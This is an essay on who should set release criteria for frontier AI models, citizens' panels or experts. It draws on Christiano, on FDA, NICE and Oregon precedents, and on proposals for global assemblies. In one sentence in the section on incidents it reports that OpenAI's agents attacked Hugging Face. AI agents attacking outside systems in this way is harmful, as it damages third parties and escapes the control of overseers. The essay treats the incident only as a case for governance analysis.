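The philosopher Thomas Christiano develops a political version of this split in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012). In it, citizens choose society's basic aims, the trade-offs between them, and any side constraints (limits on what the state may do to pursue those aims), while experts and officials work out the means.

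Christiano gives two reasons. People learn about their own values and interests in everyday life, without special training. And people's backgrounds influence their choice of aims more than their scientific theories, so it matters more that everyone counts when society chooses its aims. On this view, citizens should set the ratio of R to W, while experts determine p. Christiano has elections in mind, where voters choose between parties with different packages of aims. But parties rarely campaign on how sure a developer should be before it releases a model, which is a reason to ask a panel.

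Besides choosing aims, citizens also judge whether anyone is pursuing them. They can suggest research questions or notice things that don't fit the experts' theories. For example, an office worker who sees that her colleagues have stopped checking a model's figures has found something worth testing.

The arrangement works only if experts serve the aims that citizens have chosen. Christiano relies on four things to keep them in line:

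- solidarity between experts and citizens who share the same aims;
- people who know enough of two fields to translate between specialists and the public;
- competition between experts with different outlooks;
- sanctions, such as the loss of a good reputation or of office.

Christiano warns that when one group funds the expertise, the results may reflect that group's interests. In frontier AI, developers fund the expertise and also decide which outsiders may examine their unreleased models. He wants citizens to be in charge, but a panel that chooses the acceptable risk has little control if only the developer can measure the risk.

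### The four parts of the criterion

| Part | Lay judgment can settle | Lay judgment can inform | Lay judgment cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Which harms count, and how much worse one is than another | Which harms specialists have missed | Whether a model could cause them |
| Measurement | Which way to lean in doubtful cases | Which situations the tests should cover | Whether a test detects what it should |
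| Threshold | How much risk of a given harm is acceptable | What people would gain or lose from a release | Which capabilities create that much risk |
| Standard of proof | How sure to be, and who has to show it | What evidence outsiders would find credible | Whether the evidence is good enough |

**Harm.** California's law and OpenAI's framework set very different minimum numbers of victims for the harms they cover. No experiment could show which figure is right, so a lay panel is as well placed to choose as anyone. It could also decide that some people need more protection than others. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for vulnerable groups in schools, hospitals and prisons.

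However, whether a danger is real doesn't depend on how a panel votes. In Christiano's scheme, experts rule out theories that have no substantial support among specialists. They should not rule out a harm just because nobody has a test for it yet, which is what OpenAI did in its 2025 framework.

**Measurement** is the part that depends most on specialists. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which trivial changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time. A panel that saw only a single refusal rate would not know how sensitive it was to such changes. Members can still help by describing how people would really use a model, so that testers don't cover only straightforward cases.

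**Threshold.** *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* distinguishes risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of a harm, from capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do. Companies tend to conflate the two. British nuclear regulation uses risk thresholds. It treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries with two such limits, operators whose risk falls between them must reduce it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

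A panel could choose figures like these for AI, as long as its members understood what the numbers meant. Experts would then have to model how a capability might lead to the harm and find the capability level at which the risk exceeds the limit, because a panel that set that level directly would be guessing.

Developers mostly work with capability thresholds, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they often leave out a margin of safety for errors in assessment. These thresholds still contain a judgment about acceptable risk, but outsiders can't easily identify it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that evaluations based on such thresholds can implicitly encode a tolerance for risk, and recommends setting thresholds through deliberation among many stakeholders. Such deliberation has hardly begun. *Evaluating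 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider a score of zero on whether it had consulted the public or regulators about acceptable risk.

Levy and Perl would make the separation compulsory. A public authority would set an acceptable failure rate after public deliberation, and statisticians would then test whether the system met it. Developers could not choose the rate. A serious limitation of the testing method is that it measures accidental failures, such as a car's braking system missing a pedestrian because of glare, but not deliberate attacks. OpenAI's cybersecurity criterion is mainly about people who look for a model's weaknesses. The authority could still set an acceptable level of risk first for such attacks, but a certificate based on these tests would not cover them.

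**Standard of proof.** The release rule turns the ratio of R to W into a standard of proof. If R is 99 times W, the decision-maker must be more than 99% sure that the model has not crossed the threshold. If R is 999 times W, the decision-maker must be more than 99.9% sure.

The more certainty a criterion requires, the more testing a developer must do. Suppose the threshold is one dangerous answer per 1,000 requests. A model exactly at that level would pass n independent tests without a failure with probability 0.999^n. Getting this probability below 5% takes about 3,000 tests, below 1% about 4,600, and below 0.1% about 6,900. These percentages are not the same as p, which also depends on what experts had reason to believe before the tests. The threshold is the same in all three cases, and a panel could choose between them if it knew what the extra testing would cost.

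A panel could also decide who bears the burden of proof. Inconclusive tests block a release if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but not if critics have to show that it is dangerous. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for nothing more when test scores are low, and a panel might want a stricter rule.

Lay people can sometimes judge whether the evidence meets the standard, as criminal juries routinely do. But when a verdict depends on whether a test would have revealed a hidden ability to write exploits, jurors would mostly be deciding which expert to believe.

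### Experts who disagree a hundredfold

The division between citizens and experts assumes that experts can supply a usable p. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists prominent people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) through 20% (Yoshua Bengio) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered one such question in a 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

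These figures are about AI in general and partly reflect different definitions of catastrophe, so nobody should put them into the rule for a single model. But suppose one group of experts put a model's p at 0.01% and another put it at 5%. A panel that believed the lower figure would refuse release only if R were more than 9,999 times W. A panel that believed the higher one would allow release only if R were less than 19 times W. If R were between 19 and 9,999 times W, the panel's values couldn't determine the decision until someone decided which experts to trust.

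Christiano doubts that lay people can justifiably side with some experts over others unless nearly all the experts agree. He would let policy makers act on any theory with substantial expert support, even if they can't say why it is better than its rivals. That may be tolerable for the minimum wage, one of his examples, but in AI it would let a developer choose the lowest risk estimate that has such support.

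Averaging the estimates favours caution. A panel that gave the lower figure 80% of the weight and the higher one 20% would get a p of about 1.01%, just too high for release if R is 99 times W. A more extreme method, minimax, ignores probabilities and minimises the worst possible loss. The worst loss is R from releasing and W from withholding, so minimax rules out every release whenever R is larger. Jeffrey regarded it as extreme pessimism, though he conceded that maximum caution is sometimes right and that he could not say when.

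How cautious to be when experts disagree is partly a question of values, and a panel could answer it. The panel might, for instance, require every serious school of experts to estimate that p is below the limit. Experts would still play a large part in deciding which schools are serious.

### Harms that people refuse to trade off

Some people won't name a ratio. If a panel decides that nothing could justify any chance of human extinction, R is infinite and the limit is zero. Nobody can prove that p is zero, so the panel has banned every release, even of models its members would consider harmless.

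Christiano's side constraints are a better way to express the refusal. A panel could say that no developer may sell a model that gives step-by-step help with making a pathogen, however much medical research the model would speed up. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that numerical limits on risk tend to reflect concern with total harms and benefits, while other ways of deciding what is acceptable may rest on fairness or human rights. People who reject a trade-off may be objecting that nobody asked for their consent, and lowering the risk limit would not address that objection.

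A constraint still needs a standard of proof, because testers can't be certain that a model will never give the forbidden help. American aviation rules set a practical standard that doesn't demand certainty. Failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, which very nearly forbids them.

Constraints give no guidance when releasing a model and withholding it both carry the forbidden risk. If a model might help someone start a pandemic but might also help to stop one, a panel that refuses to compare the two chances has not told the developer whether to release it.

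### Values inside the measurements

Douglas's main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists have examined the same slides of female rats' livers at least three times, with different results. The paper industry requested the third examination, in 1990. The seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some growths, so they voted and counted four votes out of seven as a consensus. Their review led Maine to relax its rules on dioxin.

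A pathologist who classifies every doubtful growth as harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, and one who classifies them all as cancer will tend to make it look more dangerous. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, because livers from the higher doses showed other damage they could recognise, and most of the doubtful growths were on those slides. Douglas thinks values can guide how scientists classify a doubtful slide, but don't entitle them to call a clear tumour healthy tissue.

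AI testers face similar cases. Suppose they put 1,000 dangerous requests to a model, and it gives four clearly harmful answers and ten that might help an attacker a little. The failure rate is 0.4% without the ten and 1.4% with them, so the model meets a 1% limit only if the ten don't count as failures.

Before the tests begin, a panel could decide whether doubtful answers count as failures, though it should not grade the answers itself. The testers would then have less freedom to favour the result their employer wants. They would still have to judge which answers are doubtful, and no panel could foresee every such choice. Publishing the figures both with and without doubtful answers counted as failures would at least show outsiders how much the rule affected the result.

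### Briefings that steer the panel

Members also depend on others for their facts. An organiser quoted in the blog post *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) found the choice of experts "highly significant" in a citizens' jury, and the post calls for opposing briefs. The post draws on one person's experience, but it fits what happened in Belgium, where organisers changed the speakers because the members had become too critical.

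A shift in the ratio can reverse a decision. A panel that hears mostly about cures the model might help to find may settle on a ratio of 99, while one that hears mostly about attacks on hospitals may settle on 999. If p is 0.5%, the first panel approves the model and the second refuses it, even though neither has heard anything false.

Organisers can check for this by convening a second panel with different witnesses. They can also ask for the ratio in two ways, first as the number of safe models worth holding back and later as the highest acceptable chance of a mistake. If the answers differ widely, the members don't yet have a settled view, and the organisers should report a range. A developer whose p falls inside that range can't claim that the public has approved the release.

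### Before and after an incident

Some supporters of assemblies divide the work by task rather than by the parts of a criterion. They would ask an assembly to say what society values and how much risk society will bear, and later to review whether institutions acted legitimately. They would not ask it to diagnose a technical incident, which requires speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would act within limits an assembly had already set.

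This agrees with Christiano's scheme, in which citizens choose the aims and judge the results. It also adds to the release rule, which covers only the decision to release. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a panel could not have worked out what had gone wrong in time to help. But an earlier panel could have said when a developer must stop its agents, and a later one could have considered whether OpenAI complied.

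Review and diagnosis are harder to separate than this suggests. Whether a company acted responsibly often depends on what its engineers could have foreseen, which is a technical question. A reviewing panel would need a diagnosis from investigators who don't work for the company, or it would have to rely on the company's own account.

### Legitimate criteria and unsafe models

People at risk have a better reason to accept a limit set by a panel with a public mandate than one set by a developer, but the mandate does not make the limit safe. *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) argues more generally that even a fair procedure does not automatically produce good decisions.

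Suppose a panel properly settles on a ratio of 99, and experts put p at 0.5% when the evidence, correctly analysed, supports 5%. The developer then releases a model that, by the panel's own values, it should have withheld. Better tests might have prevented this mistake, whereas a second panel would not have. Levy and Perl acknowledge a similar gap in their scheme, since a system can pass a badly chosen test, be certified, and still be dangerous in use.

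Even a legitimate limit and accurate estimates will not prevent every unsafe release. If each model has a 0.9% chance of being unsafe and the limit is 1%, every model passes. After 100 such releases, the chance that at least one was unsafe is about 60%, if the risks are independent. OpenAI alone launched four models between September and November 2026. Panel members who would find 60% unacceptable need to set a limit on the combined risk of many releases. Organisers who ask about only one model will not learn whether members object to the combined risk.

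## Where have lay judgments shaped approval standards in other fields?

No developer has asked the public for the ratio in the release rule, but health agencies have asked lay people about similar trade-offs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked people with obesity how much risk they would accept to lose weight. NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, asked a standing panel of citizens when it should exceed its usual price limit. Oregon used residents' opinions to rank the medical services it would pay for.

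### The FDA's survey on weight-loss devices

The FDA sponsored the survey and worked on it with RTI Health Solutions, a research company. *Patients at the Center of Regulatory Decisions* (González, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) reports that 540 American adults answered online. All reported a current or past body mass index (weight relative to height) of at least 30, the usual threshold for obesity. Respondents compared hypothetical devices that differed in weight loss, likelihood of side effects, type of surgery and dietary restrictions. FDA clinicians helped choose these features. *Medical Device Decision Analysis* (Gonzalez, Johnson and Hauber, 2012) reports that the researchers first tested a draft in nine face-to-face interviews.

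Researchers use this method, called a discrete-choice experiment, to infer a person's limits from the options she picks. Suppose people's choices suggest that each extra percentage point of weight loss adds 2 points to a device's appeal, while each extra death per 10,000 patients subtracts 6. They would then need three more percentage points of weight loss to accept one more death per 10,000. The release rule needs a ratio of the same kind. However, the survey involved no deliberation.

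In the published results, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a device with a 0.01% risk of death only if she expected to lose about 10% of her body weight and keep it off for five years. The researchers also built a spreadsheet that calculates the minimum benefit patients would require from any device with the features in the survey, so the FDA did not have to run a new survey for each product.

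Under its 2012 guidance, the FDA may approve a device whose risks only a minority of the intended patients would accept, if patients and doctors have the information to choose well and can understand it. This is why it matters how much risk the more tolerant patients would accept. The *Patient Centered Benefit-Risk Project Report* (2015) from MDIC, a partnership of regulators, companies and patient groups, quotes the guidance.

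### How the FDA used the answers

The first test was the Maestro, an implant that sends electrical pulses to the nerve carrying signals of hunger and fullness between the stomach and the brain. In the main trial, researchers randomly assigned 239 people to a working device or a dummy. Innolitics' *Maestro Rechargeable System*, a copy of the FDA's summary of the evidence, gives the results:

| Measure after 12 months | Target | Result |
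|---|---|---|
| Advantage over the dummy in excess weight lost | At least 10 percentage points | 8.5 points |
| Patients who lost at least 20% of their excess weight | At least 55% | 52.5% |
| Patients who lost at least 25% of their excess weight | At least 45% | 38.3% |
| Patients with serious harm from the device, its implantation or the therapy | Below 15% | 3.7% |

The device missed its effectiveness targets but met its safety target. FDA (2014) asked an expert panel to discuss the clinical data and the group of patients for whom the manufacturer wanted approval. The panel thought the 18-month data supported lasting weight loss and agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

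The FDA approved the device in January 2015. In its announcement, reprinted by ENEWSPF (2015), the agency said it had considered the trial and the panel's advice, and had also looked at the survey, which showed that a group of patients would accept the device's risks for the weight loss it was likely to bring. The manufacturer had to follow at least 100 patients for five years.

RTI International, the survey company's parent, called this the first time a patient preference study had affected the approval of a new device, but its *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* adds that nobody can say how much weight the agency gave the study. According to Fierce Biotech's *In new guidance FDA says it may approve devices*, the head of the FDA's device division liked to boast at conferences that the approval rested on the survey. The announcement suggests the survey played a smaller role.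 It probably made the missed targets easier to excuse, but the experts already favoured approval.

By a rough comparison, the trial results may also fall short of the survey's example. At the participants' average body mass index of 40.9, patients with a working device lost about 9.5% of their total weight in a year, close to the example's 10%. But patients with a dummy device lost about 6%, so the pulses accounted for only about three percentage points. The trial data covered 18 months rather than the example's five years.

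The trial was also far too small to show that the risk of death was as low as 0.01%, the limit the survey gave the FDA. Nobody died, but because 157 people used a working device, this rules out only risks above about 2%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a risk above 0.01% with the same confidence would take about 30,000 patients without a death. An estimate of the risk would therefore have to come from other evidence, such as records of similar operations.

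The agency published draft general guidance on patient preferences later in 2015 and final guidance in 2016. Companies may submit preference studies alongside their clinical data but don't have to, which gives them a reason to submit only the favourable ones. *A Proposed Framework for Patient-Focused Policy* criticises the guidance for not specifying what kind of data the agency will accept. European regulators interviewed for *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies* said they rarely receive such studies and do not consider them systematically.

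### NICE and the price of a healthy year

NICE judges treatments partly by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer period in worse health that people value equally. In 2008 NICE normally recommended treatments that cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Economists estimated the costs and benefits, but they could not calculate whether a child's QALY should count for more than an adult's.

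NICE put questions of this kind to its Citizens Council, which according to Participedia had 30 members serving three-year terms. In November 2008 it asked the council in what circumstances it should recommend treatments that cost more than the usual limit. Two of the 29 members present said never. The other 27 voted on 15 possible reasons, as NICE Citizens Council's *Departing from the threshold* (2008) records:

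| Votes out of 27 | Reason to exceed the limit |
|---|---|
| 24 | The treatment saves lives |
| 23 | The health service's negligence caused the illness; the treatment would prevent more harm in future |
| 22 | The patients are children; the treatment has a major impact on the patient's family |
| 21 | The illness is extremely severe; the treatment encourages innovation |
| 20 | The illness is rare |
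| 19 | No alternative exists |
| 16 | The treatment has a major impact on society |
| 13 | The patients are socially disadvantaged |
| 10 | The treatment extends life |
| 9 | The condition lasts a limited time |
| 2 | A company's negligence caused the illness |
| 0 | The people asking for the treatment are very persuasive |

Nearly all the members would make an exception for patients whom the health service had injured, but hardly any would for people harmed by a company. Perhaps they thought the health service owed something to the patients it had injured, while a company should pay for the harm it causes.

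Ten of the 15 reasons won a majority, and many treatments would qualify under at least one of them. The members voted only on whether each reason should count. They acknowledged that they disagreed about how much weight each should have, and that the weights remained uncertain.

Exceptions also harm other patients. Suppose the health service pays £60,000 for a treatment that provides one QALY, when the same money would have bought three QALYs for other patients. The exception results in a net loss of two QALYs, but nobody knows which patients lost out. In *The NICE Cost-Effectiveness Threshold*, McCabe, Claxton and Culyer (2008) warn against accepting special pleading because NICE knows too little about the patients who would go without.

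### What NICE adopted

NICE did not turn the votes into a rule. Its board assesses the council's reports, according to iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016). The council saw its November report as support for existing practice, because committees already had to look beyond economics under NICE's written principles on social values, which the council had helped shape.

Around this time, NICE created a formal exception for treatments that extend life when a patient is close to death. *NICE's new methods* links the exception to criticism of NICE for rejecting several cancer drugs. That criticism probably had more influence than the council, which had given life extension only 10 votes of 27. The council had ranked life-saving treatment first, but a drug that adds three months is not obviously life-saving.

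In a January 2008 report, the NICE Citizens Council (2008) concluded by 24 votes to 2 that NICE should take the severity of a disease into account. NICE now multiplies QALYs by 1, 1.2 or 1.7 depending on severity. The highest weight effectively raises a limit of £30,000 to £51,000. This rule is consistent with the council's conclusion, but NICE introduced it only in 2022, so the council was at most one influence among many.

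The public may yet affect the size of the weights. NICE chose 1, 1.2 and 1.7 first and is now asking people whether they match public values, a test it proposed in recommendations from a newer public dialogue. Participants in that dialogue also doubted that life-extending treatment for people near death deserved extra weight, much as the council had in 2008. A larger survey on severity began its main phase in January 2026, and NICE expects the final report by the end of 2027.

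Public values also affect how health is measured. NICE (2025) describes a new "value set" for converting patients' descriptions of their health into numbers, which is meant to better reflect the views of today's public. Politicians, however, decide the basic price limit. When the government moved to raise it to between £25,000 and £35,000, NICE wrote that the elected government should decide the overall level of spending in a tax-funded service.

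### How well did the council deliberate?

*Citizens at the centre* (Davies, Wetherell and Barnett, 2006) is an ethnography of the council's first years, based on close observation of four meetings between 2002 and 2005. NICE changed how it ran the meetings during that time. Davies and colleagues concluded that the changes gave members more room to use their own kind of expertise and that deliberation increased perceptibly, but that important problems remained.

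NICE also set limits on the members' work. A chapter of *Citizens at the Centre* describes how NICE, which faced hostile critics, designed the council and the kinds of question it would answer to fit around its existing procedures for consulting patient groups and companies. This was a sensible way to avoid duplication, but it meant that the institution under criticism decided what the public could discuss.

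The study ended three years before the 2008 vote on exceptions, so it can't show how carefully members argued then. But it helps explain why a vote count is incomplete evidence. A majority of 24 might have thoroughly discussed who would lose funding, or might simply have liked the idea of saving lives.

### Oregon's first list

Around 1990, Oregon planned to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer services. A state commission had to rank the services, and legislators would fund as many as the budget allowed, starting from the top. Residents discussed their values at community meetings. In a telephone survey, about a thousand people rated how bad various symptoms and disabilities would be. The commission combined those ratings with estimates of what each treatment cost and achieved.

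The formula divided a treatment's cost by its benefit, which was the improvement in a patient's quality of life multiplied by how long it lasted. Treatments with the lowest cost per unit of benefit ranked first. Suppose that capping a damaged tooth costs $40 and brings a benefit worth 0.3 years in full health, while an operation that saves a young patient's life costs $4,000 and brings 30 years. Both cost about $133 per healthy year, so the formula ranks them equally and in effect counts saving one life as equal to capping 100 teeth.

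On the draft list, surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb, which can kill) ranked close to dental caps. The commissioners found such rankings counterintuitive and stopped using cost-effectiveness as the only basis for the list.

Some experts blamed poor data and technical errors. David Hadorn, a health policy researcher, argued in 1991 that better data would not have helped, because cost-effectiveness leaves out the "rule of rescue", people's wish to give priority to anyone whose life is in immediate danger. The example of the teeth supports him, because even if its figures were accurate, most people would still treat the dying patient first.

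*Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* later tested a similar explanation on economics students. One survey asked the students to rate how bad three states of health were. A second asked them to choose which patients to treat, including some with fatal appendicitis. Their choices did not follow from their ratings. Oregon had used people's judgments of how bad a condition would be to answer a different question, whom to treat first.

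For the revised list, the commission grouped treatments into broad categories and ranked the categories. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care and then by treatments that prevent death without full recovery. Treatments that bring little or no improvement came last. Within each category, the commissioners used data on outcomes and quality of life, and considered whether the order was reasonable. *Priority setting* (Dixon and Welch, 1991) reports that the finished ranking covered 714 pairs of conditions and treatments.

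The federal government rejected the plan in 1992, saying it discriminated against disabled people, and approved a revised version the following year. It objected partly to the telephone survey. Most people in a general sample have never had a disability, and they may rate life with one as much worse than disabled people do. Public ratings can therefore lower the priority of care for disabled people, who as a minority have little influence on the result.

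### What made lay judgments usable

The FDA and NICE asked lay people fairly narrow questions. Others supplied the technical estimates, such as how often an implant fails for the FDA's survey or how much a cancer drug costs for NICE's council, and the lay participants judged which trade-offs were worth making. Oregon divided the work in a similar way, but its first formula converted people's ratings into a priority order that the ratings did not support.

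Both agencies also had to explain their decisions. The FDA published the targets that the Maestro had missed. NICE published its council's votes, so outsiders can see that the exception for patients near death did not match the council's priorities. But giving reasons did not oblige either agency to follow lay opinion, and the FDA never said whether it would have approved the device without the survey.

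Oregon's commissioners looked at the decisions their rule would produce before they applied it. A panel that settles on a ratio for releasing AI models could do the same by checking which existing models the ratio would have blocked. If the result surprises the members, they need to recheck either the ratio or the estimates.

### Why AI is a harder case

The three health cases differ from the release of a frontier model mainly in who bears the risk.

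| | Weight-loss implant | Treatment above NICE's limit | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | The patient | Patients who receive the treatment | Users, the developer and perhaps others through research |
| Who may lose | The same patient | Other patients of the same health service | Anyone the model helps to harm, including non-users abroad |
| Can they refuse? | Yes | No, but they can vote for the government that funds the service | No, and many have no vote where the developer is based |
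| Main evidence | A randomised trial | Trials and cost data | Capability tests and expert opinion |

The FDA can approve an implant even if only a minority of patients, say 10%, would accept its risks. This rule makes sense because the other 90% can refuse the implant and lose nothing. Applying the same rule to an AI model that can help attack power stations would let the 10% of users keenest to have it expose everyone else to the risk of attacks.

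Suppose a model puts its 100 million users and 300 million non-users at a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and every user would accept that risk in return for using it. Users surveyed would support the release, but about 3,000 of the expected deaths would be among non-users, who gained nothing. Limiting dangerous functions to approved customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, may lower the risk but doesn't give the people who remain at risk a choice.

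Organisers could also survey non-users, asking how much danger they would tolerate for somebody else's benefit. Oregon's experience suggests that organisers shouldn't infer the answer from what people would accept for themselves. NICE's question is closer to the one about AI, because council members were deciding mostly for others. Still, any member might fall ill and need an expensive treatment, whereas a villager who never uses a model may have little to gain from its release. Some non-users would benefit from medical research that the model speeds up, but a panel can't assume that all would.

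The FDA's method suits AI systems whose users bear most of the risk. When a doctor uses AI to read a scan, the patient could benefit from a better diagnosis or be harmed by a worse one. The Australian jury on medical AI accepted the technology with conditions. Emotional attachment to a chatbot also mainly harms the user. People could weigh that risk against the comfort or help they get, although someone already dependent may not be the best judge.

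The FDA's spreadsheet let the agency apply one set of preferences to many devices, which would suit the AI industry, where new models appear every few weeks. But the FDA could keep a device off the market if the benefits fell short. In AI, the developer usually decides whether to release a model, so it could commission a survey and choose whether to use the results after seeing them.

Estimates of AI risk are also much weaker than those for medical devices. The Maestro trial could not measure a small risk of death, but surgeons' long experience of abdominal operations helps in estimating it. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted attacks, and no one can run a randomised trial that gives a dangerous model to some countries and withholds it from others.

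Oregon's commissioners could see that something was wrong without finding the error in the formula, because everyone knows that untreated appendicitis can kill and that a damaged tooth usually doesn't. An AI panel would lack this advantage, because nothing in its members' experience would make an expert's estimate look strange if it were ten times too low.

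## What would make a lay verdict count in a release decision?

The FDA can keep an implant off the market, so a survey of patients can make a difference to what the agency does. A panel that advises an AI developer has no such power behind it. The company can thank the members, publish their report and release the model on the day it had planned. Five conditions would give the panel's judgment more force:

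- A body with authority over the release, such as a legislature, gives the panel a mandate. It asks a specific question and says in advance what will happen to the answer.
- The members have some control of the agenda, so that they can widen the question and call witnesses of their own.
- Someone other than the developer chooses the witnesses and checks the developer's evidence.
- The decision-maker has a duty to answer each recommendation in public, with reasons, by a fixed date.
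- Ignoring the result has a consequence, such as a delay or the loss of a licence.

Each condition is less effective without the others. If a panel's decisions had legal force but the developer wrote the briefings, the law would be enforcing the developer's own view of its model. If the developer must respond to a verdict but faces no consequences, it can explain why it will carry on as before. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily changed some of their documents after consulting the public, but they gave up little by doing so.

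Fines are an unreliable way to enforce a lay panel's limit. Suppose a release that breaks the limit would earn a developer $500 million, the fine is $1 billion, and the regulator has a 30% chance of proving the breach. The expected fine is $300 million, so the developer can still expect to profit from the breach. It would be better to keep the model off the market until a regulator has confirmed that it meets the limit, because the developer then gains nothing by leaving its compliance unproven.

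A legislature could provide that a panel's limit takes effect after 60 days unless legislators vote it down. Elected politicians would still have the last word, but they would have to reject the limit openly. Giving the panel the last word would run into Lafont's objection to blind deference.

### Proposals for the whole world

In August 2026 Hélène Landemore, the defender of lotteries, proposed a global consultation in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She had already argued for random selection, with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). She would still prefer to begin with citizens' assemblies that meet in person, but fears there may not be time. Her plan has three stages:

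1. Widely used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI ask people what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models combine the answers into a draft, which can show where regions disagree.
2. People from around the world discuss the issues with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies follow, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly can ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

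The first stage could be quick. Landemore points out that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week. But even a huge sample can mislead if it includes only users. Suppose a billion of the world's eight billion people use chatbots, and 70% of them would accept a certain risk, compared with 40% of everyone else. Consulting only users would show 70% support, when the true figure for the whole population is about 44%.

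Landemore accepts that a text written in this way would have limited legitimacy. The developers' models would ask the questions and summarise the answers, and she regards the developers as interested parties. She also cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Her remedy is to have people check the draft in the later stages.

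Her plan depends on governments for its mandate, since only they can provide official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the final text would not be enforceable in court, but governments and campaigners could cite it, and anyone who flouted it would damage their reputation. She also expects that countries and companies that refused to take part would lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. That penalty would be real only if the governments that control the chips agreed to it.

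A worldwide list of things AI must never do could supply a release criterion with side constraints, such as a ban on helping to make pathogens. Somebody would still have to decide how sure a developer must be that its model obeys them.

A month later, Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed a global assembly for a different purpose, to help rivals trust each other. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game theory problem based on a parable by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. In the AI race, the stag is a pace slow enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one laboratory or country can gain by racing.

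A laboratory's decision to slow down depends heavily on how much it trusts its rivals to do the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each laboratory, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while another laboratory races is worth nothing. A laboratory with one rival should slow down only if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to do so too. With four rivals, it needs the same confidence that all four will slow down. If it gives each an independent 85% chance of doing so, the chance that all four will is only 52%, so it races even though it trusts each of them fairly well.

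Landemore and Tang think the solution is assurance, which requires verification and a witness all sides believe. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September could do some of the verifying. But the laboratories engage these evaluators and define the thresholds, so the results can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The proposed assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of laboratories and national governments.

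That independence would help protect the assembly's agenda and briefings, but no government would be obliged to respond to its findings. Organisers could hardly recruit members in China without the state's permission, and other governments might then doubt that those members spoke freely. If the assembly reported that a laboratory had broken a commitment, its rivals would most likely start racing again. That would punish the laboratory without a court, but it would harm everyone else too. The assembly would therefore be most useful for checking limits that the rivals had already accepted.

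The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, would instead link citizens' deliberation to the United Nations. The UN planned its first Global Dialogue on AI for July 2026 in Geneva. Finlay (2026) explains in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that a scientific panel of 40 researchers builds the evidence, which the Dialogue turns into direction for policymakers. The campaign wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be central to such governance. On 31 July it published recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September it was running workshops to design a toolkit for the assemblies.

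In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025), who support a global assembly on AI, list "institutional docking" among the steps towards one, meaning roughly that it should connect to a body able to use its results. They describe a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, launched in 2024 with the backing of Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, which planned to start deliberating on AI in early 2026. A citizens' track in the Dialogue would give such assemblies an official audience. But the Dialogue doesn't license AI models, so any consequence for a developer would have to come from national governments.

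### Proposals with a government behind them

A government can make a lay verdict count through its purchasing. Kevin Frazier's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (June 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. The council would select three constitutions, and developers would have to train models on one of them to qualify for federal contracts. Developers, research organisations and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit constitutions.

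A developer would refuse to comply if doing so cost more than the contracts were worth. Frazier expects few to refuse, and expects large firms and charities to come to prefer models that meet the government's standard. However, experts from government and industry would compile the council's training materials, so developers could influence both the options and what members know about them.

A constitution also governs how a model behaves, and following a good one doesn't show that the model is safe enough to release. Frazier would leave developers free to offer models trained to other standards, so a company could sell the government an approved model and everyone else a more dangerous one. The government could close this gap by refusing to buy from any developer that released a model in breach of a panel's criterion.

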